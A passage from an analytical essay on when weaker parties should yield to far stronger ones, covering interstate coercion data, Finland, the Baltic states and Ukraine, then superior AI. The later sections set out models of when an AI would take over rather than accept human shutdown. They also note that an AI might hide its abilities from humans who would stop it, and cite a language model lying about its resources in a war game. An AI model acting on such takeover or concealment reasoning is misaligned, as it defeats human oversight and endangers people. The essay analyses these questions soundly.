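Sechser's theory is that a powerful challenger gives the target more reason to worry about its own reputation but doesn't compensate it for this. The figures fit this theory, but they also fit others, because each comparison is based on only one characteristic of the challenger. For example, strong states may make harsher demands. Sechser also cites a more elaborate study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, which found that states with a nuclear advantage win crises *more* often.

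A larger difficulty is that challengers choose whom to threaten. A state with a small army will usually threaten only a target that it expects to yield, while a state with a huge army can risk threatening a target that might refuse. A weaker party that can see what a powerful neighbour wants may also hand it over before the neighbour makes a threat, and the dataset does not record these concessions.

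Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 70, the weaker state gives way at a hint. The strong state makes explicit threats in the other 30, and 11 succeed. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 37 percent, although the strong state got its way 81 times. Now suppose a less powerful state also has 100 disputes, gets its way quietly in 20, and threatens force only in the 10 where it feels confident. If 6 of those threats succeed, its recorded rate is 60 percent, although it got its way only 26 times. These numbers are invented, but they come close to Sechser's figures for military spending, even though strength helps a great deal in the example.

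The data are good evidence that weaker states often refuse explicit threats from stronger ones, which is enough to refute the prediction that they always surrender. The data are much poorer evidence that strength itself provokes refusal, because nobody can count the concessions that weaker states made silently, and the Athenian envoys at Melos would have been right about those cases.

### Fear for survival

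The most lopsided cases involve the United States. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* lists 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. In 23 of them it chose coercion, which Haun defines as threatening force or using a limited amount of it to make the target comply. In the other seven it took what it wanted by force, or tried to. American leaders relied on threats alone in 19 cases, and the threats failed in 13.

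The United States still achieved its core aims in 20 of the 30 crises. Its threats failed much more often than it failed to achieve those aims. A state that refuses a threat may still lose what it was asked to give up, because the stronger state may take it by force or return with milder demands and heavier threats.

Haun thinks weak states refuse mainly because complying would endanger their survival. They may lose part of their homeland or control of their own policy (as when the demand is for a new government), or conceding may make their rulers look so weak that enemies at home overthrow them. A great power's strength makes these dangers more likely, since a state that could easily win a war has little reason to settle for a small concession.

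His main example is the end of the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and after weeks of bombing Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to leave. President George H. W. Bush rejected the plan and gave him 48 hours. The Iraqi army could have met that deadline only by abandoning its heavy weapons and prepared defences. Saddam was willing to leave Kuwait, but he feared that a humiliating retreat would expose Iraq's southern border and set off a revolt, so he chose a ground war he had only a slim chance of winning. Iraqi Shia and Kurds did rise against him after the war, which suggests he judged the danger correctly.

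In the running example, a ruler who expects to be killed in a coup if he surrenders may value surrender at −30, worse than the −20 from fighting, even though his people would be better off surrendering. He refuses, and an observer who calculated the payoffs for the whole country will call him irrational. Haun's theory therefore explains many refusals without showing that they were good for the population.

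The rival theory holds that the target refuses because conceding now would expose it to more demands later. Haun doubts that this commitment problem explains most refusals. His doctoral thesis, *On Death Ground* (2010), covers 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003, and he found that coercion succeeded in just over half. The rate is higher than Sechser's partly because Haun includes successes that took limited force. Great powers could have broken their promises in nearly all of these crises, yet most of the targets conceded. Haun thinks the great powers found ways to reassure them, such as acting in coalitions, bringing in a third great power or making concessions step by step.

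This is a fair point against treating distrust as a complete explanation, but the two theories overlap more than Haun's contrast suggests. Losing its heavy weapons would have endangered Iraq only if someone later took advantage of the loss. If Saddam could have trusted everyone not to, he could have left the tanks behind, so this is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Fear of a revolt at home is different because no American promise could have removed it, and Haun's theory adds most here.

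Haun also shows that the stronger side sometimes hopes for a refusal. In January 1991 the White House worried that Saddam would give in and stay in power with his best troops intact. Suppose the stronger party in the running example would gain an extra 15 from destroying its opponent's army. A fight would then be worth 105 to it, more than the whole prize, so getting the prize alone could not satisfy it. We can't infer from a threat that "failed" in such a case whether the weaker party was being stubborn.

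### Testing the explanations against each other

Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, tested several explanations on two large collections of international disputes. Two of these explanations keep the assumption that each state acts as a single rational agent:

- The weaker state may doubt that the stronger one will carry out its threat.
- The weaker state may expect to make an occupation so expensive through guerrilla war that the stronger state won't stay. Even an opponent certain to win the battles then can't commit itself to keeping what it has won.

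The others drop that assumption. A state may especially value its sovereignty and territory, or its political institutions may make it hard to pass the measures the stronger state demands.

The evidence favoured two explanations for refusal, doubts about the threat and attachment to sovereignty and territory. This supports the first of the three readings of the laboratory refusals, that the stated payoffs are wrong. It also fits Sechser's finding about shows of force. But refusing because the threat looks empty is very different from accepting a hopeless fight, and some states whose refusals look heroic in hindsight were probably betting that there would be no war.

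The data are only roughly suited to this purpose. Sechser points out that both collections include disputes in which nobody made a demand, such as border skirmishes and surprise attacks. Even by a generous standard, only 6.6 percent of the disputes in one and 26.9 percent of the crises in the other match a threat in his own dataset.

Allen, Bell and Clay (2018), in *Deadly Triangles*, found that a regional rival can make a minor power more or less likely to resist a major one. They contrast Iraq, which resisted American demands after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with Pakistan, which was less inclined to resist. A two-player model leaves out the rival, which may be the main reason for the weaker party's answer.

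### How often the weaker side wins

The case for surrender usually starts from the assumption that the weaker party will lose. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and then halved the stronger side's total because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars. A later book of the same title extends the count to 2003 and shows a steep rise over time:

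| Period | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% |

The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so "won" overstates some of these outcomes. Counting them this way makes sense for a study of why great powers fail, but a weaker party that has fought to a stalemate may be in ruins.

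In the running example, the weaker party should fight rather than hand over everything if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. At the book's overall win rate of 28.5 percent, fighting would be worth 8.5 on average and surrender 0. At the early nineteenth-century rate, fighting would be worth about −8. No government should apply these averages directly to itself, because they come from wars that happened, and weak parties with no hope had more reason to give in before a war began.

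Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. A weaker side that takes the indirect approach usually wages guerrilla war, while a stronger side that takes it uses what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, chiefly attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used opposite approaches.

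An army that sets out to destroy another can't easily do so if its opponent avoids battle, and the resulting delay helps the weaker side. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. Because the stronger side expected a quick victory, its public or political elite loses patience. In Vietnam, where the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam on this measure, American forces usually won the pitched battles. The North responded by putting more of its effort into guerrilla war in the South.

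Arreguín-Toft wants to improve on Andrew Mack's 1975 theory that big nations lose small wars because they care less about them. In Mack's account, the stronger side gives up first because only the weaker side is fighting for its existence. Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it thought the sea route to India, and therefore its empire, depended on the result. He adds that Mack's theory can't explain why weaker sides have won more often over time.

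His own theory explains only a small part of that trend. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent in the second half of the twentieth. If the weaker side always won 63 percent of those wars and 24 percent of the rest, this change would have raised its overall success rate from about 26 to 33 percent. The rate actually rose from 12 to 51 percent. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the spread of nationalism or of modern small arms, which he discusses as rival explanations.

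Guerrilla war also puts the people it is meant to protect within the enemy's reach. After the British took the first Boer capital in 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, confidence in British restraint was the deciding factor in their choice to fight on. The British moved Boer families into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers still lost the war.

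A weaker side may also fight to get better terms, even if it doesn't expect to win. In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado finds that in about a quarter of the wars in his data since the 1820s, one side had ten times the other's military capacity. He doubts that misjudged strength could explain wars between such unequal sides, and proposes a model related to the chain-store models. An ordinary weak combatant fights on to pass for one of the few that will never compromise, and its opponent gradually becomes more willing to concede. In this model, military strength makes the weaker side more likely to give in before a war. Once a war has begun, however, the side that does more harm to its opponent is less likely to impose its terms. Slantchev concludes the opposite, that a side gets better terms if it can do more harm.

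### Finland and the Baltic states

Figures for whole centuries can't show what a state would have gained by accepting instead of refusing, or the reverse. The nearest thing to an experiment was in the autumn of 1939, when the Soviet Union made demands on four small neighbours within a few weeks. Germany had secretly agreed to leave all four in the Soviet sphere. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted the Soviet terms, and Finland refused.

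| | Finland | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet demands in 1939 | Land near Leningrad, several islands and a naval base, in exchange for a larger area of Soviet Karelia | Bases for 20,000 to 25,000 Soviet troops in each country |
| Answer | Offered a small part of this and refused the rest | Accepted |
| Next event | War from November 1939 to March 1940 | New ultimatums in June 1940, then occupation and annexation |
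| Losses | About 26,000 dead and about a tenth of its territory | Almost no fighting, but Soviet deportations of more than 40,000 people in June 1941 and about 90,000 in March 1949 |
| Position afterwards | Independent throughout | Under Soviet or German rule until 1991 |

The Baltic agreements promised to respect each country's sovereignty. Eight months later the Soviet government accused all three countries of breaking the agreements and demanded new governments and free entry for its army. With Soviet troops already on their soil, the three governments could no longer resist effectively, and they gave in again. The presidents of Estonia and Latvia both died in Soviet custody. Hook warned of this sequence, in which the reason for accepting the first ultimatum becomes a stronger reason to accept the next. Measured only by compliance, though, the Soviet threats of 1939 worked in three of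 four cases.

Haun mentions the Baltic concessions in a footnote as rare cases in which a great power obtained homeland territory by coercion. They count against the prediction that states resist when their survival is at stake, unless the Baltic governments believed in 1939 that theirs was not.

Finland's refusal led to heavy losses. The Soviet Union had asked for about 2,800 square kilometres and offered about 5,500 in return. After the war it took roughly 35,000 and gave nothing, and more than 400,000 Finns left their homes in the lost areas. Some of Finland's most experienced leaders had wanted to concede more before the war, including Marshal Mannerheim, who commanded the army during it. They were right if Stalin would have stopped at his original terms.

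Nobody knows whether Stalin would have taken all of Finland if it had accepted his demands. On the second day of the war he recognised a puppet government of Finnish Communists, which suggests that he meant to take the whole country, although he may have improvised this once the fighting began. He dropped the puppet government to make peace. By then about 127,000 Soviet soldiers were dead or missing, according to Russian figures published in the 1990s, and Britain and France were talking of sending troops. Finnish resistance had probably convinced him that conquest would be harder than he had thought, as we would expect if the case for resisting is right.

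The comparison still has several weaknesses. Finland had more people than any of the Baltic states, and an attacker had to get through forests, lakes and a narrow isthmus in winter. The Baltic countries are flat, and after Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland they had no land route to help. A Baltic government that copied Finland might have lost its army in a week or two and been annexed anyway. The four governments probably responded differently partly because Finland had a better chance of holding out.

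Later events also shaped these outcomes. Many of the deaths in the Baltic states, including the murder of most of their Jews, came under the German occupation of 1941 to 1944, which might have happened even if they had refused the Soviet demands in 1939. Finland fought the Soviet Union again in those years, on Germany's side, and about 60,000 more Finns died. It stayed independent partly because its army was still holding a line in the summer of 1944, when Stalin wanted his divisions for the advance on Berlin. For decades afterwards, it had to consider Moscow's wishes in its foreign policy.

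The four cases are still fairly good evidence that the Soviet promise of 1939 was worthless to those who relied on it. They can't establish that resistance would have saved Estonia, but they weaken the claim that conceding is the cautious choice, since the three states that conceded to avoid a disaster suffered one anyway.

### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about 144 million people and 900,000 active-duty soldiers, compared with about 41 million and 200,000 in Ukraine. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Russia was roughly eight times as strong as Ukraine, well above his threshold. American officials feared that Kyiv would fall within days. President Vladimir Putin demanded that Ukraine disarm and stay out of NATO, and he urged its army to overthrow the government. The government refused and stayed in Kyiv, and by early April the Russian army had withdrawn from the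 area around the city.

Ukraine had reason to distrust Russian assurances. In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, Russia seized Crimea, where Ukrainian units barely fought. Within weeks, Russia was backing an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, which Ukraine did fight. Yielding Crimea spared many lives there but didn't bring peace.

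Russia and Ukraine negotiated in the first weeks of the invasion, and Ukraine was willing to become neutral in return for guarantees from other powers. Drafts that *The New York Times* published in 2024 show two of their disagreements. Russia wanted to limit the Ukrainian army to 85,000 soldiers, while Ukraine proposed 250,000. Russia also wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. Because Russia would have been a guarantor, it could have blocked any response to its own attack. Russia's terms would have left Ukraine with a small army and nobody to enforce the guarantees, and a disarmed party has most to lose in that situation. Historians disagree about whether a deal was close.

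Ukraine has suffered terrible losses by refusing to surrender to Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2025 that more than 46,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, and outside estimates were higher. By that autumn, the United Nations had confirmed the deaths of more than 14,000 civilians, a figure it considers too low. Nearly six million people were living abroad as refugees, and at the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of the country. But by resisting, Ukraine had kept its government, its army and about four fifths of its land, when many observers had expected it to lose all three.

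To judge whether this was worth it, we would have to know what surrender would have brought. In Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops held for about a month, the Ukrainian authorities found more than 400 bodies after the troops left. This is evidence of how Russian soldiers treated people under their control, but they were fighting a war at the time, and a country that surrendered at once might have fared more like Crimea. Ukraine also had a large and continuing supply of foreign weapons and money, which Finland mostly lacked. Much of that help came only after Ukraine's army had shown that it would fight, so an estimate of the country's chances based on the forces of February 2022 would have been too low.

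Any verdict will depend heavily on the final terms, and at the end of 2025 the two sides were still far apart. Russia was demanding the part of the Donetsk region that its army had failed to capture, and an American draft plan that November would have given it that land. The area contains a line of cities that Ukraine had spent more than ten years fortifying. Giving it up would shift power sharply in a single concession, like giving up the mountain pass in Fearon's later model, so Ukraine had a reason to refuse even if it was ready to accept the loss of everything Russia already held.

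## How far a vastly superior agent can dictate terms

Finland and Ukraine both held on to land and independence because their attackers lost so much in fighting them. A sufficiently superior opponent might lose almost nothing when a weaker party refuses its terms. Much of the recent writing on this problem concerns future AI systems, but the basic result applies to any two parties.

### The cap on what a certain loser can keep

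A party that is certain to lose a fight can keep no more of the prize than its opponent would lose by fighting, which is 10 in the running example.

Let c be the stronger party's loss from a fight, and suppose its growing superiority reduces c from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1. The weaker party's payoff from a fight remains −20. By the same reasoning as before, committing to refuse any offer below c is better for the weaker party than surrendering the whole prize only if the probability that the stronger party notices the commitment is greater than 20/(20 + c).

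| Stronger party's loss from a fight | Most the weaker party can keep | Commit if the chance of being noticed exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 67 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 95 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.5 percent |

In the last row, the weaker party risks 20 to gain 0.1, so one failure cancels the gains from 200 successes. It also has to know c almost exactly, because an opponent who would lose only 0.1 by fighting will fight rather than concede 0.2.

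The stronger party's doubt about how the weaker party will respond also stops helping the weaker party. When c is 10, a stronger party that fears a refusal does best to leave the weaker party 2. When c is 0.1, leaving even 1 gives the stronger party 99, while a fight gives it 99.9, so it should demand everything even if it is sure that the weaker party will refuse.

Readiness to resist loses less of its value if the weaker party would lose more than the prize by surrendering. Suppose the stronger party would also take things worth 15 from an opponent that always gave in. As c falls from 10 to 0.1, the minimum chance of being noticed at which a commitment is worthwhile rises only from 17 to 25 percent. But this protection is weak because it depends on a loss of 0.1 mattering to the stronger party. So small a loss would hardly matter if the stronger party could seize the extra things by winning,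 or wanted to make an example of someone.

A party that is certain to win a war can still suffer heavy losses. A small state with a few nuclear weapons, for example, might be sure to lose and still do its conqueror more harm than the conquest was worth. The cap depends on how large c is compared with the stakes, so the dispute about AI is largely about whether greater capability would make a fight less damaging.

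### Would a superior AI offer terms?

The hopeful argument starts from Fearon's puzzle. Since fighting is wasteful, an AI whose goals conflicted with ours should prefer a settlement to a war. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, appeals to the common view among social scientists that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade for rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate. Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, defends this position. He doesn't think a settlement is guaranteed, but he sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war between humans and AIs, namely uncertainty about strength, unenforceable promises and indivisible prizes.

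The philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the same theory and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He thinks each side would find the other's strength unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile tools, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent.

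Goldstein also thinks the two sides would find it hard to keep a war limited. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or spare each other's cities, because both can recognise the same boundary and each has something to protect. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have less to spare in return for its restraint. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions.

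Goldstein's argument is more convincing on information and promises, because he gives specific reasons to expect trouble. But he deliberately considers only AIs with roughly human levels of power. He thinks bargaining theory doesn't apply to vastly stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. A commenter on his LessWrong post of the same title objected that negotiation "looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem".

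Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity, would have no need to bargain. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he responds to people who expect such an AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives about 0.00000005 percent of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the energy to leave a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

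People who expect humans to buy their sunlight often cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that a country can gain from trade even with one that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

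This calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth feeding them. Similarly, a superintelligence would trade sunlight for human goods only if it couldn't use that sunlight to produce something better.

Yudkowsky's argument rebuts the claim that an indifferent AI would spare Earth simply because the solar system is large, but it is less decisive against bargaining backed by force. Arnault might not give away $77, but he might pay it to end a nuisance lawsuit. If the prize is the Sun's whole output, Earth's sunlight falls below the cap as long as humans could destroy more than half a billionth of that output. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI able to enclose the Sun could also prevent this, or that it would refuse on principle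 to give in to threats, as his own decision theory recommends. Earth's share is also this small only once the AI can capture the Sun's whole output. An AI still confined to Earth would be competing with humans for land, energy and materials, and humans would need a much larger share of those.

### How much the AI needs people

The economist Garett Jones has pointed out that powerful people today usually trade with the powerless rather than destroy them. *AGI & War*, a forum post, answers that human work currently produces most of the economy's value, so killing people would destroy most of what a conqueror might want. An AI that could do the same work more cheaply would lack this reason for restraint.

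Thompson (2025) argues that in several circumstances even a purely self-interested superintelligence would stop short of taking everything. If humans can flee to a rival AI, competition between the AIs limits what each can take. An AI without rivals has a stake in everything humans will produce, so it gains more by regularly taking a share than by ruining them. Even an AI with no long-term stake may pay for what it wants if humans can withhold their future output. These are good reasons for restraint, but they give little protection once the AI no longer values what humans produce.

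Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this dependence and the threat of resistance into one model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. It could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, so it depends on them for 1 − θ. If bargaining fails, humans can destroy a further fraction γ of that output. Let x be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will agree to leave them more than x only if

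x < (1 − θ) + γ

For example, suppose AI technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for his calculations, humans then need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI depends on humans for 4 percent of its output and they can destroy another 3 percent, their combined leverage of 7 percent isn't enough to secure that tenth. An AI that didn't need humans would leave them what they need only if they could destroy more than a tenth of its output. The limit here is the cap from the running example, with the AI's need for human cooperation added.

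Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if they failed to agree, which can be much worse than what it had before they met. Humans could therefore rationally accept an AI's terms and still be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Even if Barnett is right that there would be no war, that would not make the settlement a good one.

Human leverage in the model shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the damage humans can do stays the same, that damage falls from 3 percent of output to 0.3 percent. Competition among humans weakens them further. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Control over a scarce input, such as computer chips, helps the group that holds it, but not necessarily anyone else.

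Mohseni thinks unequal partnerships last in nature because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, structures that help most complex cells produce energy, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Similarly, most horses and mules in the United States disappeared once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

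The conclusion depends heavily on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't prove. He assumes that a more capable AI needs humans less, and that the harm humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. He sets γ to zero for most of his results, so they don't apply to a population that can still resist effectively. The AI must also want what humans have. Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them, and Mohseni agrees that humans would keep what they have if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But he expects conflict over resources because an AI with unlimited goals could always use more.

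Humans might also keep their share because the AI cares about them. Researchers call an AI *aligned* when its goals match human values or intentions. In Mohseni's model, an aligned AI gives humans resources because it values their welfare, so they don't need to threaten it. But he calculates that as an AI with unlimited goals becomes more capable, it has to care more about humans for them to keep their share, because it could use those resources to produce more and more of the other things it wants.

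### Bargaining before the gap opens

A vastly superior AI would probably not start out that way. Humans might be able to stop it while it was still gaining power, so their bargaining position would be strongest early on. Powell described this problem of shifting power, in which the rising side can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Goldstein thinks the problem would be severe because AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps, especially if AI systems help to design their successors. Some of the things the two sides are most likely to bargain over would also shift power between them. A compromise that let an AI improve itself would give it an advantage in the next negotiation, and one that included an off-switch would give humans an advantage.

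In Mohseni's model, humans stop further development when they expect the later settlement to be worse for them than the present one. Stopping can leave both sides worse off than a binding agreement to share the later gains. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one has a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni therefore recommends securing commitments while humans can still stop the AI, because later they would be bargaining from a weaker position.

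Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at the choice from the AI's side. The AI can work under human control, which means accepting that humans may shut it down, or it can take over. Suppose it earns 1 in every period it operates, values a reward one period later at 99 percent of the same reward now, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period. Staying under human control is then worth

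1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If the AI takes over, it loses C and one period's reward, but it can then run forever. A takeover is therefore worth 99 − C, and the AI takes over whenever C is less than about 49. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless a takeover would leave the AI worse off, because humans who foresee a takeover will try to shut the AI down first.

Much of this stark result comes from the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to permanent shutdown and C were 10, the AI would need about a 61 percent chance of success to prefer trying. The model also fixes the chance of shutdown in advance, so humans can't offer better terms. With C still at 10 and a takeover certain to succeed, cutting that chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period would raise the value of staying under human control to about 91, compared with 89 for a takeover.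 Both sides could then prefer peace, if humans could convince the AI that they would keep the chance that low. Saklakov's finding that an aligned AI wouldn't fight adds little, since he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for fighting.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, another forum post, discusses bargaining between AIs and raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. Such commitments would reassure humans only if humans could check them, and an AI could also credibly commit to carrying out threats.

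### Making restraint believable

A government with far better AI than its rivals would face a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They doubt that AI would necessarily make trampling possible, but they argue that reassuring rivals would be in America's own interest, because a rival that believed trampling was possible might start a war to prevent it.

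A country that could become dominant has trouble making believable promises, for two reasons beyond the usual ones. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial next to what the country could gain once it was dominant. The country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and because power may change the leaders it already has.

One remedy is to give leaders more to lose by breaking the promise. American leaders could, for example, publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking their word would embarrass them. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, since voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. They also propose *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make later trampling very difficult or impossible. These address changing intentions more directly, because a later government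 couldn't decide to ignore them. Their suggestions include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities.

Patell and Guest think it is hard for America to make its restraint credible to a rival that is certain America will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if the rival has doubts. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by starting a preventive war that removed the danger, and 100 if America later trampled it. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that America would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that America would then use it to trample the rival. The overall chance is 24 percent, which is high enough for the rival to attack. To change that, America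 needs to lower the rival's estimate that it would misuse its advantage from 80 percent to below about 67 percent. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that America would get it, America would have to bring that estimate below 20 percent.

The rival in this example still has a choice because its attack could work. Once it could no longer prevent American dominance or do much harm, America would have less reason to reassure it, so guarantees of this kind have to be in place before then.

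### Language models that are losing

Researchers can't test how a superintelligence would treat a helpless opponent, but they have put current language models in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

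No model ever surrendered or made any concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions, including a minimal one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

GPT-5.2's results show how a reputation for restraint can invite pressure. In games without a deadline, it usually held back, its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the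 difference.

Payne suggests that training may have made the models more willing to escalate than to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Claude gave a reputational reason for escalating against GPT-5.2, writing that accepting its opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". It wrote this on turn 40, the last turn of the game, when a reputation could no longer help it. People who refuse unfair offers in anonymous experiments may be making a similar mistake.

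The games provide little evidence about hopeless resistance, because both sides were superpowers and either could win. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, so a model that conceded ground got no credit in the win rates for avoiding a catastrophe. The findings had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported them in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. The 95 percent in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, not all-out nuclear war. Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them through the accident rule.

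Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, gave models an explicit reason to surrender. Fifteen newer models played 54 matches of a strategy game in which each tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear weapon. They could also exchange messages, propose peace and issue ultimatums, but they accepted only 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 peace offers. States, by contrast, complied fully with about 41 percent of the threats in Sechser's data.

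The scoring explains at least part of this. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0, while a player that accepted an ultimatum got 0.5. A player trying to maximise its points should therefore refuse an ultimatum if it thinks it has more than a one in six chance of winning, since one sixth of 3 is 0.5. If defeat had been as bad as it is in the running example, the same player would have needed a much better chance:

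| Offer | Points for accepting | Refuse if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, with defeat worth 0 | 0.5 | 17 percent |
| Peace, with defeat worth 0 | 1 | 33 percent |
| Ultimatum, with defeat worth −20 | 0.5 | 89 percent |

A model that refuses under the actual rules may therefore just be taking a sensible gamble, and might surrender readily if defeat were worth −20. The instructions may also have encouraged refusal, because they named two ways to win and presented peace only as a way to force a draw. Players couldn't see how much uranium their opponents had, so a model often couldn't tell that it was close to defeat. The acceptance rates are only rough, because there were so few matches and the rules changed between versions of the game.

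The one accepted peace offer came from a model that was clearly ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium it needed for a bomb, though it had only 24, and offered a draw as the alternative to defeat. GLM 5.2 accepted because it had only 11 units and couldn't reach its opponent's launch site in time.
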